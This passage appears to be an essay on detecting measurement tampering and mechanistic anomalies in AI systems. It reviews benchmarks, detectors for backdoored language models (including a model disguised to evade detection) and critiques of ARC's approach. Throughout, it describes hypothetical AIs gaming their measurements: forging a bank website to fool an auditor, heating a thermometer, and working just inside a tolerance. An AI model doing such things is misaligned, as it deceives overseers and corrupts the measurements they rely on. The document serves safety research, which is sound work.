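Any detector of abnormal mechanisms needs examples of normal ones. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* defines the task to include a set of trusted inputs on which a network's behaviour is normal "by assumption". Someone has to choose that set, and their purpose can influence what counts as abnormal through that choice, even if purpose is not part of the detector itself. A reading that sunlight has raised will look abnormal if the householder collects the trusted readings in winter with the blinds down, but normal if the gardener collects them on the south-facing wall in July.

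That choice needn't reflect a purpose, though, because an inspector could always use the first month after the factory sealed the instrument. Nuclear inspectors could use a related technique to check that nobody has altered their radiation detectors to hide a treaty violation. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) describes how to vary a detector's settings at random and keep the resulting spectra as a signature. The researchers want to check one detector against the signature of another of the same type, but differences in manufacture and wear also affect the output. A mismatch therefore shows that the two detectors differ, which isn't yet evidence of tampering.

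A trusted set should also be free of tampering, which is hard to check without already having some idea of what tampering is. ARC's method tolerates a small share of bad cases in the set, but someone has to estimate an upper limit on that share.

### How well detectors work

Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

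The first benchmark for tampering, by Roger and colleagues, has four datasets: the vault programs, the stories about an AI with a profit target, texts that a language model rewrites according to a list of conditions, and short functions with tests. The training sets range from 3,825 stories to 113,560 functions. The measurements always match the true outcome in the trusted part of each dataset but sometimes don't in the untrusted part, and the detectors aren't told during training which untrusted measurements are wrong.

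One technique trains a detector to recognise cases where the measurements contradict one another, on the theory that something like tampering has happened there. It did best on the stories but fell far short of a detector trained on the true outcomes, which was almost perfect. On the vault programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines. On the functions, the baselines beat most of the special techniques, and none of them came near the detector trained on true outcomes. The models tested were fairly small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

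Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors on faulty answers instead of faulty sensors. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. They trained the detectors on easy questions with names from the first group, then tested whether the detectors flagged the models' use of the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

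No detector worked on every task. Among detectors trained only on trusted data, the best average AUROC was 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. For Llama, the detectors averaged about 0.9 or higher on the arithmetic tasks but only 0.53 on classifying a text as positive or negative, even though the model had learned to answer in both ways. Most tasks were easier for the detectors in earlier versions that used only the names Alice and Bob, probably because an unfamiliar name was enough to identify the faulty cases. A detector can therefore score well by using a difference unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

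More recent results are much better. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) repeatedly make small random changes to a network's parameters and record how its error on each input changes. If the network handles two inputs by the same mechanism, their errors should rise and fall together. An input is suspicious if its errors correlate only weakly with those of the trusted inputs.

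They tested the method on backdoors, hidden rules that someone deliberately trains into a network. One of their language models answered helpfully unless the user's biography suggested a software engineer, in which case it produced a hostile phrase. The method had an AUROC of 0.98 on this model, while the best of four competing detectors had 0.76. It also worked perfectly on a model whose trainers had disguised its internal activity to evade detection. This is good evidence that methods can separate distinct mechanisms, but a planted backdoor may be much more distinct than tampering that an AI arrives at while pursuing its usual goal. The method also separates unfamiliar inputs when there has been no tampering. In a network trained on pictures of animals and vehicles, photographs of house numbers formed their own groups.

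### Unusual but honest

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, centers a criticism on this tendency to flag innocent novelty in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). In his example, a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to steal the diamond, and the AI guarding it builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond falls back into place, and the cameras show it there. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that a detector could treat this as the usual reason the cameras show a diamond and still flag a tampered camera. He expects false alarms even when a robber brings an unfamiliar kind of drill.

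The robot battle passes the path test because the diamond in the vault still produces the pictures. So Matolcsi's objection applies to a way of detecting tampering, not to the path test as a definition. But to apply the path test to an AI's plans, someone would have to find the part of the AI's predictions that corresponds to the diamond being in the vault, which is the problem ARC was trying to solve.

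ARC has proposed separating tampering from new but honest plans by imagining each plan half done. A half-done honest defence may fail and leave the vault empty, but all the cameras will show that. A half-done tampering plan may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing none. A program could therefore delete different parts of a plan and check whether the predicted pictures ever conflict.

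Matolcsi considers this clever but has several doubts. He sees no clear connection between deleting actions and ARC's work on explanations. The number of partial versions of a plan doubles with each action, so a plan with 20 actions has about a million, although he expects a more efficient search could help. An AI could also hire people to do the tampering, and a half-finished hiring plan need not produce conflicting pictures. Finally, if a robber attacks the cameras and an honest AI defends them, half of the AI's defence would protect only some of the cameras, so the pictures would conflict and the honest AI would appear to have tampered. Matolcsi reports that ARC has no solution to this last problem.

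In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, another of Matolcsi's posts, an ARC researcher said false positives were among the objections that worried them most. Christiano has since said that ARC has much clearer answers to Matolcsi's questions about what its explanations must cover, but those answers don't address false positives. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says that finding explanations at all is probably the main bottleneck. ARC has recently spent little time on using explanations to define training goals in terms of the causes of a reading, he adds. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

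### Where to draw the line

*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* argues that detecting tampering is more likely to work than training a strong model on a weaker model's labels in general. Critics replied that there is usually no clear line between desired and undesired behaviour. If people train an AI to avoid everything they have labelled as tampering, the best remaining strategy may have most of the same effects without fitting the label. For example, an AI that must not touch a thermometer could point a fan heater at it.

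The path test can handle the fan heater by dividing up its effect. If the heater warms the room by 1 degree and the bulb by 4 degrees more, one degree of the rise in the reading is legitimate and the other four are not. Other cases really are matters of degree. A camera with a 60-degree field of view sees a strip about 4.6 metres wide at a distance of 4 metres, so a poster one metre wide on the far wall takes up about a fifth of the picture's width and is part of the room. At 87 centimetres from the lens, the same poster fills the whole width. As someone carries it forward, the picture shows steadily less of the room behind, but there is no particular distance at which the poster stops being part of the room and becomes tampering.

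Clear tampering still differs from clear legitimate influence even if the boundary between them is gradual, and an inspector could set a tolerance in bits. But an AI would then have a reason to work just inside that tolerance. One critic thought this wasn't a big problem where people can effectively check what the AI does, because tampering then brings little advantage. People will also want AI systems to do tasks that humans can't check, and neither the critics nor the defenders of tampering detection expect ordinary supervision to be enough for those.

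### Quantities that people define

The path test needs a measured quantity, and the natural-latent account can supply one only if nature contains a suitable summary. Wind chill only partly meets this condition. It combines air temperature and wind speed into one number meant to show how cold the weather feels on bare skin. Heat loss from skin is a physical process, but the formula also depends on choices about whose face to consider and what counts as calm air. When the United States and Canada adopted a new formula in 2001, the wind chill for −10 °C with a 30 km/h wind changed from about −27 to about −20, without any tampering or change in the weather.

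Natural latents can help explain what is wrong when someone warms the thermometer at a weather station, because air temperature is a good candidate for a natural quantity. They don't help when someone secretly changes a constant in the station's wind chill formula, because the original and altered formulas are both functions of the same temperature and wind speed, and only the weather services' decision makes one of them correct.

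Exam grades depend even more on convention. A student's answers may reflect a real and fairly stable ability, but an exam board set the boundary between a B and a C. Suppose a student practises on old papers and improves from a C to a B. Whether that counts as learning the subject or merely learning the exam depends on what the grade is supposed to show. A clerk who changes a C to a B in the register is clearly tampering, and we can tell without finding any natural summary, because the clerk broke the rule that defines the grade.

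Two of the four datasets that Roger and colleagues built also have targets that people define. A function is correct if it does what its written description requires, and a company has made its profit if the bank's records show it under the rules of accounting. In one story, an AI forges the bank's website to fool an auditor. That is plainly tampering, but profit doesn't summarize the physical world the way temperature does, and an inspector would have to get the definition from the people who set the target.
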